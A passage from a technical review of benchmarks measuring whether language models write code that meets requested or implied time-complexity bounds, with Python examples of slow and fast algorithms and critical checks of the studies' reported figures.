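A full version would need two controls. It should state each request once as an upper limit and once as an exact growth rate, to distinguish misreading the request from being unable to meet it. It should also have the model solve each problem with no bound in the prompt, because a model that ignored every bound would still appear to meet one whenever its default algorithm happened to fit.

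## Bounds implied by input limits or by a reference solution

When the prompt states no bound, the model has to infer one from the input and time limits. If the code is judged against a reference solution instead, the model usually has no access to it and can only use the fastest algorithm it can find.

When a time bound is implied, a slow program has one more possible cause than when the prompt explicitly asks for O(n log n). In either case, the model may be unable to produce a fast enough algorithm, or may choose a suitable one and implement it inefficiently. With an implied bound, it may also have failed to infer the required speed, which does not violate any explicit instruction.

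The main studies of implied bounds measure how often models write slow programs, but mostly do not have the model state the bound, so they cannot show whether a model that wrote a slow program had described the bound correctly. Their results are easier to interpret in one respect. An implied bound is an upper bound, so no program fails for being too fast, whereas many did when BigO(Bench) required slower complexity classes.

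### Comparison with one human solution

*EFFIBENCH* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024) compared models' programs with fast human ones on 1,000 LeetCode problems. The researchers began with 2,605 problems and kept those that call for standard textbook algorithms, such as sorting or binary search, and for which they could run a human solution. The reference for each problem was the top-starred solution on LeetCode's discussion forum. For each problem, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a program that generates test inputs, and every solution ran on 100 tests.

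The 42 models in the study are now old. GPT-4's working programs took 3.12 times as long as the reference solutions on average and 13.89 times as long in the worst case. Their total memory use was 6.36 times as high on average and 43.92 times as high in the worst case. The memory figures partly repeat the time figures, because total memory use adds up the memory in use over the whole run. A program that holds the same amount of memory for three times as long has three times the total.

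A ratio of about 3 is weak evidence about complexity class. Suppose a set operation costs as much as ten comparisons. On n different items, the set-based duplicate finder then costs 20n and the pairwise one n(n − 1)/2, so the ratio of their costs is

[n(n − 1)/2] / 20n = (n − 1)/40.

The ratio is 3.1 at n = 125 and about 2,500 at n = 100,000. An inefficient linear-time program could be three times slower than the reference at both sizes, and an average over all the tests does not show whether the ratio grows with n.

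The worst ratio was about 14, which suggests that few of the measured programs both had a much worse time complexity than the reference and ran on large inputs. However, the tests may have included few large inputs. Huang and colleagues also calculated ratios only for programs that passed every test, so the comparison would have excluded any program that exceeded the ten-second limit.

This selection also makes it hard to compare models. StarCoder2-15B, an open model, had a time ratio of 2.59, better than GPT-4's, but weaker models mostly solve easy problems, where fast code is easier to write. From an older to a newer version of GPT-3.5-turbo, the share of problems solved rose from 42.3% to 49.3%, and the time ratio rose from 3.18 to 3.40. The newer version may write slower code, or it may solve some harder problems that the older one failed.

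### Speed and correctness in one score

A successor benchmark, *EffiBench-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), tests 26 models in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go, and includes failed programs in its score. It uses 623 problems from five contest and practice sites, favouring ones released after October 2023 because models were less likely to have seen them in training. If no human solution was available in one of the languages, OpenAI's o3-mini translated one from another language, with instructions to keep the algorithm and its complexity. The reference time is that of the fastest accepted solution available.

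A program that fails any test scores zero. Otherwise its score for time is

min(1, T_reference / T_model),

so a program that takes twice as long as the reference scores 0.5, and one that is faster than the reference scores 1. Qwen3 32B has the highest average, 62.2%, which Qing and colleagues describe as about 62% of human efficiency.

Most of the missing 38 points have nothing to do with how fast its working programs run. Qwen3 32B fails 29.6% of the tasks, and each failure scores zero. Dividing the time score by the share of tasks solved gives the average score of the working programs:

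| | Tasks solved (%) | Time score (%) | Time score of working programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 70.4 | 62.2 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.8 | 61.3 | 84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.2 | 47.8 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4 | 47.8 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6 | 24.5 | 56 |

Some of the failures may be slow programs, since the tests have a ten-second limit. But when Qing and colleagues cut the limit to five seconds for six models, no model's time score fell by more than 0.07 points. Programs that just miss the limit must therefore be rare, though a program in a much worse complexity class could miss it by a wide margin.

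The scores also vary by language in ways that growth rates can't easily explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro solves 79.9% of the tasks in both Python and Go, but its working programs score an average of 83% in Python and only 39% in Go. Most of this difference probably comes from constant factors, which a complexity requirement doesn't cover, such as how the Go programs read input or handle memory. A model could also choose a worse algorithm in one language than in another, but hardly often enough to produce a difference this large.

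Typical working programs run at close to the reference's speed. Without the cap at 1, the median ratio of reference time to model time is 0.97 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.82 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's median program takes about 22% longer than the human-written reference. A program in a worse complexity class would usually be much slower than the reference on large inputs.

Qing and colleagues also classified the causes of slow code from three models. Algorithmic complexity accounts for 37.1% of the cases for GPT-4o, 29.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Claude it ranks third, behind redundant computation and poor implementation, although they call it the dominant cause.

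A reference solution can have a higher time complexity than necessary, so code that matches it does not always reach the best known growth rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote faster programs than the reference on 20.7% of tasks, and in a sample of those programs, about a fifth were faster because of lower algorithmic complexity.

### Old problems with new limits

*AlgoBench* isolates the inference better because it alters contest problems. Song and colleagues started from 300 fairly hard problems from Codeforces, AtCoder, Kattis and LeetCode, and labelled each with its usual algorithm and complexity. They applied ten kinds of change, such as raising the input limit, adding updates between queries, changing the quantity to optimise, or adding a condition that breaks a greedy method (one that always picks the option that looks best at the moment).

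One original problem gives a fixed array of up to 100,000 numbers and asks for the sums of many ranges. The usual solution stores running totals, so each sum takes a single subtraction, and answering Q queries on n numbers takes O(n + Q) time. In the altered version, the array has up to 200,000 numbers, and each of up to 200,000 operations either adds a value to every number in a range or asks for the largest number in a range. Running totals can't find the largest number in a range, and scanning the range for every operation could take 200,000 × 200,000 = 4 × 10¹⁰ steps. The intended solution takes O((n + Q) log n) time and uses a lazy segment tree, which stores summaries of blocks of the array and postpones updates until a query needs them.

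Language models drafted 1,212 altered problems, and 598 survived four checks:

- the original solution had to fail, by giving a wrong answer or exceeding the time or memory limit;
- a new reference solution had to agree with a slow but reliable one on at least 1,000 small inputs;
- the new text had to differ enough from the old one;
- the new reference solution had to meet the target time and memory bounds.

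The first check removed the most candidates, 347. Without it, the old solution would still have worked on 38.7% of the accepted problems, compared with 3.2% after all four checks.

The basic prompt includes the problem, its input limits, some examples and a request for an efficient program, but it doesn't specify a growth rate. Some of the altered problems test more than speed. In the range example, the old algorithm would be wrong even with unlimited time.

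### How AlgoBench checks the time bound

A verifier decides whether a program meets the target bound, using three layers of evidence:

- it analyses the source code, counting nested loops and recursive calls to estimate the growth rate;
- it looks for structures typical of the expected algorithm and of the old, forbidden one;
- it times the program on inputs from 1,000 to 32,000 items, taking the median of five runs at each size.

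The verifier's timing layer fits T(n) = c·n^α·(log n)^γ and rejects a program if α exceeds the target exponent by more than 0.15. Programs faster than the target pass. Over this range of sizes, a factor of log n looks like an extra 0.12 in the exponent, so the layer can distinguish n² from n but not n log n from n.

OptT is the share of submissions that pass the correctness tests and all three layers. If the evidence is incomplete, the verifier labels the program "uncertain" and gives it no credit. A program that meets the bound with an unexpected algorithm could also fail the second layer, so OptT may undercount inventive solutions.

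Song and colleagues tested the verifier on 280 programs with known labels, including 60 written by models. Its verdicts matched the labels 91.8% of the time, compared with 86.9% for source analysis alone and 74.5% for timing alone. The 74.5% figure does not apply to BigO(Bench), which also relies on timing but uses larger inputs and a different fitting method.

### What the models scored

The two newest models in the study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, each attempted 52 problems. These are their results with the basic prompt, in percent:

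| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems, pass@1 | 92.3 | 86.5 |
| Altered problems, pass@1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| Altered problems, pass@5 | 66.7 | 80.0 |
| Altered problems, OptT | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| Incorrect submissions that reuse the old algorithm | 19.2 | 12.8 |

Both models do far worse on the altered problems. One reason may be that they had seen the originals, with solutions, in training. GPT-4o's success on original problems falls from 82.4% for those published in 2020 to 63.8% for those published in 2024, while its success on the altered versions hardly changes, from 44.2% to 40.7%. (Newer contest problems could also be harder, but then the altered versions should have become harder too.)

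The best evidence about implied bounds comes from problems in which only the input limit changes. Song and colleagues raised n in six steps from 2,000 to 200,000, and success fell most between 10,000 and 50,000. At a hundred million steps a second, a quadratic program takes one second at n = 10,000 and 25 seconds at n = 50,000, so quadratic solutions start to run out of time in this range. The share of failures that reused the old algorithm also rose with n. Success would have fallen less if the models had switched to a faster algorithm in response to the higher limit. The result doesn't show whether the models failed to take the limit into account or did so but couldn't produce a faster algorithm.

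Song and colleagues also classified 400 of GPT-4o's failed submissions by hand. They attributed 42.3% to reuse of the old algorithm, 21.8% to a relevant but slow approach, and 9.0% to ordinary bugs. Some of the reused algorithms would have given wrong answers at any speed, so the share of submissions that failed because their running time grew too fast lies somewhere between about a fifth and two thirds.

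### The gap between passing and meeting the bound

Song and colleagues report gaps between pass@5 and OptT of 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.5, but their own scores give gaps of 12.6 (66.7 − 54.1) and 19.1 (80.0 − 60.9).

Most of GPT-5.4's 12.6 points come from comparing five attempts with one:

66.7 − 54.1 = (66.7 − 55.8) + (55.8 − 54.1) = 10.9 + 1.7.

Only the 1.7 points can represent working programs that missed the bound. On these figures, about 97% of GPT-5.4's working submissions met it.

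The same calculation fails for Claude Opus 4.5. Its OptT of 60.9 is higher than its pass@1 of 56.5, although a submission must be correct to count towards OptT. At least one of the two scores must therefore use a different definition or cover different runs. The pass@5 scores of 66.7% and 80.0% are also puzzling. With five samples for each of 52 problems, pass@5 should correspond to a whole number of problems, but these scores correspond to 34.7 and 41.6.

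The gaps for the five older models are based on only 11 problems, so one problem is worth 9.1 points, which is the entire gap for GPT-4o and for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of the 11 is a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The models' programs passed its tests every time, but the verifier rejected all of them because they used a greedy rule that can give wrong answers. This problem alone can produce a 9.1-point gap, and the cause is a wrong algorithm and weak tests rather than slow code.

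A breakdown of GPT-4o's results by type of change gives a fairer comparison. On average, 39.6% of its submissions were correct and 34.1% were also fast enough, so about one correct submission in seven missed the bound or could not be verified as meeting it. But this breakdown is also inconsistent with the rest of the study, where other tables report GPT-4o's pass@1 with the same prompt as 50.0% and 72.7%. The evidence supports a modest gap for GPT-4o and perhaps a very small one for GPT-5.4, but not a gap of 26.7 points.

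### Telling the model more

Song and colleagues compared six ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini:

| Prompt | Pass@1 | OptT | Failures that reuse the old algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 44.3 | 63.6 | 18.2 |
| Reason step by step | 81.8 | 63.6 | 18.2 |
| Similar old problem supplied | 63.6 | 69.7 | 15.2 |
| Revise after feedback | 52.4 | 48.1 | 22.6 |
| Keep notes on past failures | 55.1 | 49.3 | 20.4 |
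| Bound and algorithm supplied | 67.2 | 72.5 | 11.8 |

The step-by-step prompt comes closest to asking the model to describe an implied bound. It tells the model to find the input limit that matters most, work out the complexity class it requires and choose an algorithm in that class before writing code. Pass@1 rose from 44.3% to 81.8%, while OptT stayed at 63.6%. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that working out the bound helped GPT-4o-mini write correct programs but didn't help it write fast enough ones. However, the basic prompt's OptT is again higher than its pass@1, so the baseline is unreliable. Song and colleagues also report no score for the model's bounds, so a slow program could have resulted from a wrong bound.

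Song and colleagues describe the last method as asking the model to identify the change of algorithm, but the prompt they print gives the required time and memory bounds, the expected kind of algorithm and the algorithms to avoid. The model therefore didn't have to infer the bounds or the approach to reach the method's OptT of 72.5%. That is 8.9 points above the basic prompt, a difference of less than one problem out of 11.

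OptT fell from 63.6% to 48.1% after feedback, even though the sample message points out a nested loop, states the target bound and names the data structure to use. This drop is surprising, and with so few problems it may be chance.

Results for the two newest models are more useful because they cover 52 problems. Giving the models a similar old problem and its solution raised pass@1 from 55.8% to 70.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 56.5% to 72.1% for Opus. The share of failures that reused the old algorithm also rose, from 19.2% to 27.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 12.8% to 17.7% for Opus, although the prompt warned against copying. Because fewer submissions failed, the old algorithm may not have appeared more often overall. For GPT-5.4, its share of all submissions would have gone from about 8.5% to 8.1%. Step-by-step reasoning raised pass@1 by similar amounts, to 69.9% for GPT-5.4 and 74.1% for Opus, with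 slightly less reuse for both models.

### How many failures are timeouts

When a program must finish within a time limit, the share of failures that are timeouts roughly measures how often speed is the problem. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) reports this share for 12 models, including several from 2026.

Their problems come in pairs that look alike but differ greatly in difficulty. One problem in each pair is in P, meaning that some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The other is NP-complete or closely related to an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. For example, colouring the points of a graph with two colours so that linked points always differ takes O(n + m) time for n points and m links, by colouring outwards from any starting point, but with three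 colours the problem is NP-complete. A model has to notice this difference to know what running time to aim for.

The benchmark has 12 such pairs and 2,114 versions of them. A language model rewrote each problem to remove textbook wording, and kept rewriting until a panel of four other models failed or it reached a limit of ten rounds. Some rewrites state the input limits indirectly, so the tested model has to derive them before it can infer a bound. Average success on the problems in P fell from 86.0% with the original wording to 56.4% with the last rewrite, although the same fast algorithms still worked. The drop suggests that models often recognise a fast algorithm from familiar wording. Because the rewrites were designed to make models fail, the results don't show how models would handle ordinary unfamiliar descriptions.

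Over all versions, the models solved 63.8% of the problems in P and 35.4% of the NP-complete ones. Sayeedi and colleagues sorted the failed test cases by cause, in percent:

| | Wrong answer | Crash | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in P | 46.6 | 23.2 | 30.2 |
| NP-complete problems | 33.2 | 44.1 | 22.7 |

The figures for problems in P are more relevant to time-complexity bounds, because every such problem has a fast algorithm. A timeout on an NP-complete problem doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake about complexity, since even a good exact algorithm may be too slow on a large input. For problems in P, 37.6% of test cases failed, so timeouts affected about 0.376 × 0.302 ≈ 11% of those test cases. Most timeouts in the study came from programs that try possibilities one by one and take exponential time. When the problem is in P, such a program doesn't use the structure that makes a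 fast solution possible. These figures count test cases, so a single slow program can contribute many timeouts.

Timeouts are most common among models of middling ability. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which solve 90.5% and 76.4% of the problems in P, rarely time out. Gemma 3 12B and 27B solve 43.5% and 41.5%, and 60% to 70% of their failed cases in P are timeouts. The weakest models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 4 Scout, mostly give wrong answers. A likely explanation is that the weakest models often can't write even a slow correct program, the middling ones can write an exhaustive search, and the strongest more often find the fast algorithm. On BigO(Bench), by contrast, the share of failures due to complexity rose with coding ability, but many of the programs that failed this way were faster than requested.

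Sayeedi and colleagues also tried time limits from one to ten seconds on the NP-complete problems. Average success rose only from 28.5% to 31.9%, and they conclude that most failures come from incorrect or broken programs. The breakdown of failures supports this conclusion better than the time limits do, because extra time makes programs with poor constant factors pass far more easily than programs in the wrong complexity class. A program that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 more items in ten times the time, so an exhaustive search that fails at one second will usually fail at ten. Even a quadratic program can handle inputs only √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large.

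## How and why the code departs from the bound

Timeouts and missed complexity classes show that a program departed from its bound, but not why. The program may use an algorithm that is too slow, or a suitable algorithm containing an operation that takes longer than it appears to. When the prompt asks for a complexity class slower than the best known one, the program may also be too fast.

### An algorithm that is too slow

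In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) gave six models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1,651 contest problems to solve in five programming languages. They read about 30 programs for each type of failure. Many of the programs that timed out tried every possibility or repeated a slow step after every update.

One problem asks how many triples (a, b, c) of whole numbers from 1 to N make a + b, b + c and c + a all multiples of K. A model answered with three nested loops, which look like this in Python:

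```python
count = 0
for a in range(1, n + 1):
    for b in range(1, n + 1):
        for c in range(1, n + 1):
            if (a + b) % k == 0 and (b + c) % k == 0 and (c + a) % k == 0:
                count += 1
```

The program checks N³ triples. At N = 10,000 that is 10¹² checks, or nearly three hours at a hundred million a second.

A little arithmetic makes the loops unnecessary. If a + b and b + c are both multiples of K, so is their difference, a − c, and therefore a and c leave the same remainder when divided by K. The same argument applies to b. All three numbers share a remainder r, and 2r must be a multiple of K, so r can only be 0 or, if K is even, K/2. It is enough to count the numbers with each of these remainders and cube the counts:

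```python
count = (n // k) ** 3
if k % 2 == 0:
    count += ((n + k // 2) // k) ** 3
```

This takes a handful of operations whatever the value of N.

Programs can exceed a memory bound in the same way. One C++ program in the sample reserved an entry for every pair among N items. At N = 100,000 that is about 5 billion entries, and the program crashed, so it would not appear in a count of timeouts. *Correctness isn't Efficiency* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a program that finds the largest value in every run of k neighbouring items in a list of n. Copying every run before looking for the largest values takes O(nk) memory, which is 2.5 billion references when n = 100,000 and k = 50,000. Keeping only the positions of items that could still be the largest takes O(k), apart from the output.

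Models differ widely in how often they write such code. On the Python tests, 20% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's runs timed out, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of these timeouts came from logical mistakes rather than slow algorithms. When Nogueira and colleagues told the models that their code had timed out and let them revise it up to twice, the share of timeouts across all models and languages fell by only about two percentage points. The message didn't identify the slow step, and some programs that had failed to compile may have timed out once repaired. Still, the small drop suggests that models often can't find a faster method even when told they need one.

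### A costly operation inside a suitable algorithm

In its textbook form, breadth-first search takes O(n + m) time on a graph with n points and m links. This program follows the textbook and records how many links away from the start each point is:

```python
def distances(links, start):
    dist = {start: 0}
    queue = [start]
    while queue:
        point = queue.pop(0)
        for other in links[point]:
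            if other not in dist:
                dist[other] = dist[point] + 1
                queue.append(other)
    return dist
```

Each point enters the queue once, and the program looks at each link at most twice, so the total time would be O(n + m) if every queue operation took constant time. But `queue` is a Python list, and `pop(0)` shifts every remaining item one place forward. If the starting point links directly to all the others, the queue holds n − 1 points at once, and emptying it takes about n²/2 shifts, which makes the program's worst case O(n² + m). A model that describes the program as O(n + m) is giving the bound for the algorithm, which assumes a constant-time queue.

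The extra time is easy to miss on small graphs because Python shifts list items quickly. Suppose a shift takes a nanosecond per item and the rest of the work takes a microsecond per point. At n = 2,000, the shifts and the rest of the work each take two milliseconds. At n = 1,000,000, the rest of the work takes one second and the shifts take more than eight minutes. Even on a large graph, the program runs in linear time if the points form a single chain and the search starts at one end, because the queue never holds more than one point. Replacing the list with a `deque`, Python's double-ended queue, and `pop(0)` with `popleft()` makes the program O(n + m) on every graph.

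Membership tests cause the same trouble in `unique`, the function that removes repeated items by searching a list. Its cost depends on the number of different items, d, since the list never grows longer than that, and the function makes at most about n × d comparisons. On a million survey answers from 1 to 5, it is linear in practice. On a million different customer numbers, it makes about 500 billion comparisons. The repair is to keep a set alongside the list and search the set:

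```python
def unique_fast(items):
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in seen:
            seen.add(x)
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

Another case from Nogueira and colleagues lies between a slow algorithm and a slow operation. The task was to append items to a sequence one at a time and reverse the whole sequence after each one. A model's program did exactly that:

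```python
for x in items:
    seq.append(x)
    seq.reverse()
```

The reversals move 1 + 2 + … + n items in total, so the program takes O(n²) time. For 100,000 items, that is about 5 billion moves, or 50 seconds at 100 million moves per second. A faster program avoids the reversals by tracking the sequence's current direction, adding each new item to the matching end of a `deque`, and printing the result in the right direction, which takes O(n) time overall. This fix requires a new idea as well as a new data structure, so it is harder to find than the fix for breadth-first search.

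Thirty timeouts are enough to show that both kinds of mistake occur, but not how common each one is. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) later classified 86,726 errors in model-written code, all from programs that crashed or failed to compile. It left out timeouts because an inefficient program gives no error message that identifies the cause, and finding the cause from the code takes more judgement.

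### A faster program than the prompt asked for

Suppose a prompt asks for an O(n log n) program that decides whether a list contains a duplicate. The obvious answer is to sort the list and compare neighbours:

```python
def duplicate_by_sorting(items):
    ordered = sorted(items)
    for i in range(len(ordered) - 1):
        if ordered[i] == ordered[i + 1]:
            return True
    return False
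```

A model that writes `duplicate_by_set` instead would fail on BigO(Bench) for being too fast, like most of the failed attempts at slower classes.

The models' tendency to write fast code grows slightly stronger if the prompt encourages it. In a further task, Chambon and colleagues kept the complexity requirement but also told the models to make the code run as fast as the requirement allowed. The share of problems on which a model met every requested time class fell for 12 of the 14 models, by an average of 12% of its value. (Their text reports a 30% loss for both GPT-4o and o1-mini, but their tables show GPT-4o falling only from 4.3% to 4.2%, and o1-mini from 4.5% to 3.1%.) Even the largest drop is only about five problems out of 311, so the evidence for any one model is weak, but the agreement among the models makes a real effect more likely.

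### Recalling a familiar solution

Of the possible explanations for these failures, researchers have tested the recall of familiar solutions most directly. They have also shown that a model's habits can override instructions about tools and styles, but not that they override instructions about running time. They have measured how much a model's answers differ between attempts, but not how often the complexity class changes. Some indirect evidence suggests that training rewards and running time hidden in library functions also contribute, but these explanations remain conjectures.

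The best evidence for recall comes from altered contest problems in AlgoBench. Of the GPT-4o failures that Song and colleagues classified by hand, 42.3% came from reusing the original problem's algorithm. Recall could also explain why models write the fastest solution when asked for a slower one in BigO(Bench). Chambon and colleagues suspect that models have memorised common optimised solutions.

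The fastest solution is not always the most common one, however. If a model mainly recalls common code, the code that misses the bound should fall in the complexity class that most people used for the problem, even when a faster class exists, whereas if it mainly aims for speed, that code should fall in the fastest class. Chambon and colleagues have labelled 1,190,250 human solutions, which would be enough to compare these predictions.

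Recall explains the examples from *PROBE* less well. Those problems come from CodeNet, a public collection from 2021 that includes accepted human solutions. A model recalling a typical accepted solution to the triples problem would not have written three nested loops over all the numbers. The loops follow the problem's definition almost word for word, and the program with the reversals carries out the operations as the problem describes them. The model may have translated both problem statements directly into code. This is also a conjecture, but it would help explain why models solved fewer problems when Sayeedi and colleagues removed the familiar wording.

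Properly testing whether a model is recalling code requires knowing what was in its training data. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess et al., 2026) presents such a test for bugs. It estimates whether the faulty or the repaired version of a piece of code appears in a large public code collection, and uses this to study which version a model prefers. The same method could compare `pop(0)` with `popleft()` in breadth-first search, where both give the right answer but only `popleft()` is fast.

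### What training rewards

If training rewards a model for passing tests that use only small inputs, code that uses `pop(0)` earns the same reward as faster code that uses `popleft()`. Tests with large inputs and a time limit penalise slow code, but no ordinary test penalises code for being too fast. Chambon and colleagues propose that reasoning models search well for what training rewarded and poorly for anything else, even when the training data contain what the prompt asks for.

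The benchmark allows a rough check because it tested both Llama 3.3 70B and a distilled version of it, DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B. When the prompt asked for the most efficient complexity class, the share of working programs that met the target rose from 58% for the original model to 67% for the distilled one. When the prompt asked for a slower class, the share fell from 24% to 17%. Training that rewards passing tests under a time limit would have this effect.

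The comparison does not test the explanation. The distilled model was trained indirectly, by copying DeepSeek-R1's answers. It also solves harder problems than the original model, and slower complexity classes may be more difficult to match on those problems. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same problems, reward only one copy for matching the requested growth rate, and compare their programs.

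### Costs hidden in library functions

Python does the work of `pop(0)`, `reverse()` and `in` internally, so that work isn't visible in the source code the way a nested loop is. A model that estimated running time from the visible loops alone would make the kind of mistake found in the breadth-first search and in `unique`.

*Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It asks five models 480 questions about what happens when code from 12 Python projects runs. The best model answered 37.71% correctly. The models did comparatively well on the order of steps within one function, and poorly when execution passed from one function to another. This is only loosely comparable to calling `pop(0)`, which also passes the work to another function. The questions aren't about running time, and knowing that `pop(0)` is slow requires remembering one fact about Python rather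 than following a long trace.

Models sometimes have such facts available. When DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B labelled the human solution to the segments problem, its output included the fact that Python has to scan a list to find an item. It is not known whether a model uses this fact when it writes code.

In *PROBE*, Gemini 2.0 Flash's programs timed out on 20% of tests in Python and 11% in C, where programmers write more of the work out in full. The difference could arise because library functions hide how much work they do, or because Python runs more slowly than C. A cleaner experiment would show a model two programs with the same growth rate, one with a visible inner loop and one with a library call, and compare how often it labels each program's growth rate correctly.

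### Habits that override instructions

Programmers often tell a model which tools to use or avoid, and these instructions can conflict with what the model would normally write. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) studied such instructions in more than 830 calls to 11 models. Each of the 12 main tasks had six constraints, two of which Tang marked in advance as contrary to the models' habits. One task, for example, required a web page to use the browser's built-in drag-and-drop feature instead of a library. A script checked whether the code met each constraint.

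The models met more than 99% of the ordinary constraints. They complied about nine percentage points less often with constraints that went against their habits, and they broke some of those every time. The worst failures involved CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. Outside CSS, the failure rate was 8.3%, mostly because the models broke a ban on `urllib`, a standard Python library for fetching web addresses.

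The models could state a constraint correctly in a plan and then break it in the code, and they overestimated their own compliance. This resembles a model that plans an O(n) program and then writes a quadratic one. Across the tasks, writing the constraints as short tags instead of full sentences made no measurable difference to compliance, though it cut one task's constraints from 587 characters to 129. In a small experiment, one model wrote a design and another wrote the code, and repeating the original constraints to the second model didn't measurably help either. That counts slightly against the idea that models fail because they lose track of the instruction, which is how Chambon and colleagues explain some failures after long reasoning.

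A habit of writing the fastest solution could therefore override a request for a slower class, but Tang did not test complexity requirements. Avoiding a named library is simpler than controlling a growth rate, because the library's name either appears in the code or doesn't. Nemotron-Ultra's success rate is 36 points lower on slower classes than on the most efficient class, compared with Tang's nine points. Either habits are stronger when the instruction concerns complexity, or something else contributes to the gap.

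### Differences between attempts

The same model can answer the same prompt with a fast program on one attempt and a slow one on the next. Rajput, Bonkoungou and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Stability of LLM-Generated Code*, give the example of removing duplicate customer records, which one version does with a set and another with nested loops. They had 11 models write five programs for each problem in two collections, one of which was BigO(Bench), and compared the programs that passed the public tests.

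Their measure uses opcodes, the elementary instructions that the Python interpreter carries out. If a program executes opcode i a total of cᵢ times, its share is

pᵢ = cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ,

and the measure compares these shares between programs. On a scale where 100% is the greatest possible difference, correct programs for the same BigO(Bench) problem typically differed by about 1% when they ran, with outliers of 10% to 15%. The differences grew when the researchers raised the sampling temperature.

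These figures show that correct programs vary, but not that their growth rates differ. If one program runs the same loop a thousand times as often as another, every cᵢ is a thousand times larger and every share stays the same. The measure also ignores how long each opcode takes. The test `x not in result` takes one opcode whether `result` is a list or a set, so `unique` and `unique_fast` would look similar.

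Rajput and colleagues later compared memory use in a similar way. They recorded the highest memory use so far at each step of a run, divided the resulting curve by its peak, and measured how much the shapes of two curves differ on a scale from 0 to 1. For o4-mini, the average difference on BigO(Bench) problems rose from 0.0029 at temperature 0 to 0.0126 at 0.95, while the share of correct programs rose from 69% to 80%. Dividing by the peak removes the absolute amount of memory used, which is what a memory bound limits, so two programs whose memory use rises in the same way would have a difference of zero even if one peaks at a megabyte and the other at a gigabyte.

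Variation between attempts can explain why a model meets a bound once and misses it the next time, but not why most misses are too fast when a slower class is requested, because random variation alone wouldn't favor faster code. BigO(Bench) includes 20 attempts at each request, so counting the complexity classes among the working programs would measure this variation.

### The sort that models do not add

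A programmer who has a linear program and needs one that runs in O(n log n) can add a sort and ignore its result:

```python
def duplicate_padded(items):
    sorted(items)
    return duplicate_by_set(items)
```

The running times of consecutive steps add up, and the fastest-growing one dominates, so adding an O(n log n) step to an O(n) program makes the whole program O(n log n). Adding a pair of empty nested loops over the input would make it quadratic. Chambon and colleagues report that models don't use these tricks, and conclude that models don't understand how needless code changes a program's complexity class.

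This view has some merit. The padding takes one line, can't change the answer, and follows directly from the rule for adding costs. A reasoning model has thousands of words in which to think of it. A student who understood that rule and knew that a linear-time program would fail the assignment would probably think of the padding.

Leaving the padding out may also be reasonable. Few people who ask for O(n log n) code want it to include an unnecessary sort. Good code in the training data rarely contains deliberate waste, and code reviewers remove it. The benchmark's prompt doesn't specify that a faster program will count as a failure, or that padding is acceptable. In the segments transcript, DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B described its linear running time as acceptable, so it had no reason to slow the program down.

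This reading can't explain every failure, because QwQ 32B missed most slower classes even when the prompt used big-Theta. But a model can interpret the target as exact and still miss the option of padding, just as many programmers would first look for a natural algorithm in the requested class. The reasoning models also recognised the slower classes when Chambon and colleagues questioned them, which is slight evidence against simple ignorance of growth rates.

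The missing sort is therefore weak evidence of misunderstanding. A more informative experiment would give a model a working linear-time program and ask it to make the running time Θ(n log n) without changing the output. If the model added the sort, it would show that it understands how sorting affects the running time, and its earlier failures would need another explanation, such as reluctance or not thinking to add one. If it still failed, that would support Chambon and colleagues' conclusion.

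## What makes models keep to a bound

Developers who want code that meets a bound can change the prompt, train the model further, or measure each program and ask for a rewrite. Any of these may make programs faster without making more of them meet the required complexity. For example, halving the running time of `unique` leaves it quadratic.

The number of compliant solutions depends on two things:

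compliant solutions = working programs × share of working programs that meet the bound.

Suppose 40 of a model's 100 attempts work and 20 of those meet the bound. If more practice at general coding raises these numbers to 60 and 30, users get more solutions that meet the bound, but the share of working solutions that meet it is still one half. Only a rise in that share shows that the model has become better at keeping to bounds.

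### Changing the prompt

Stating the bound raised this share from 40% to 48% for Llama 3.1 70B, and writing it in big-Theta notation helped QwQ 32B with slower classes. When Chambon and colleagues added a general request for speed to the stated bound, models on average met all of a problem's time classes less often, and the corresponding memory scores fell for 11 of the 14 models.

The ranking of models on constant factors uses the programs from this prompt. For each problem and class, it compares the program with the lowest fitted coefficient out of 20 attempts with human solutions in the same class. On problems where six leading models each had at least one success, Qwen3 32B's best program beat 79.6% of the human solutions. A model that hits the right class can therefore often write a fast program within it. The ranking covers only programs written with the instruction, so it doesn't show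 that the instruction made them faster.

Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help Llama 3.1 70B write code to a time bound. Its All@1 fell from 3.1 to 2.4, a difference of about two problems out of 311. In AlgoBench, GPT-4o-mini did best when the prompt gave both the bound and the kind of algorithm, but that comparison covers only 11 problems, and whoever writes the prompt must already know which kind of algorithm to use.

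### Training on labelled programs

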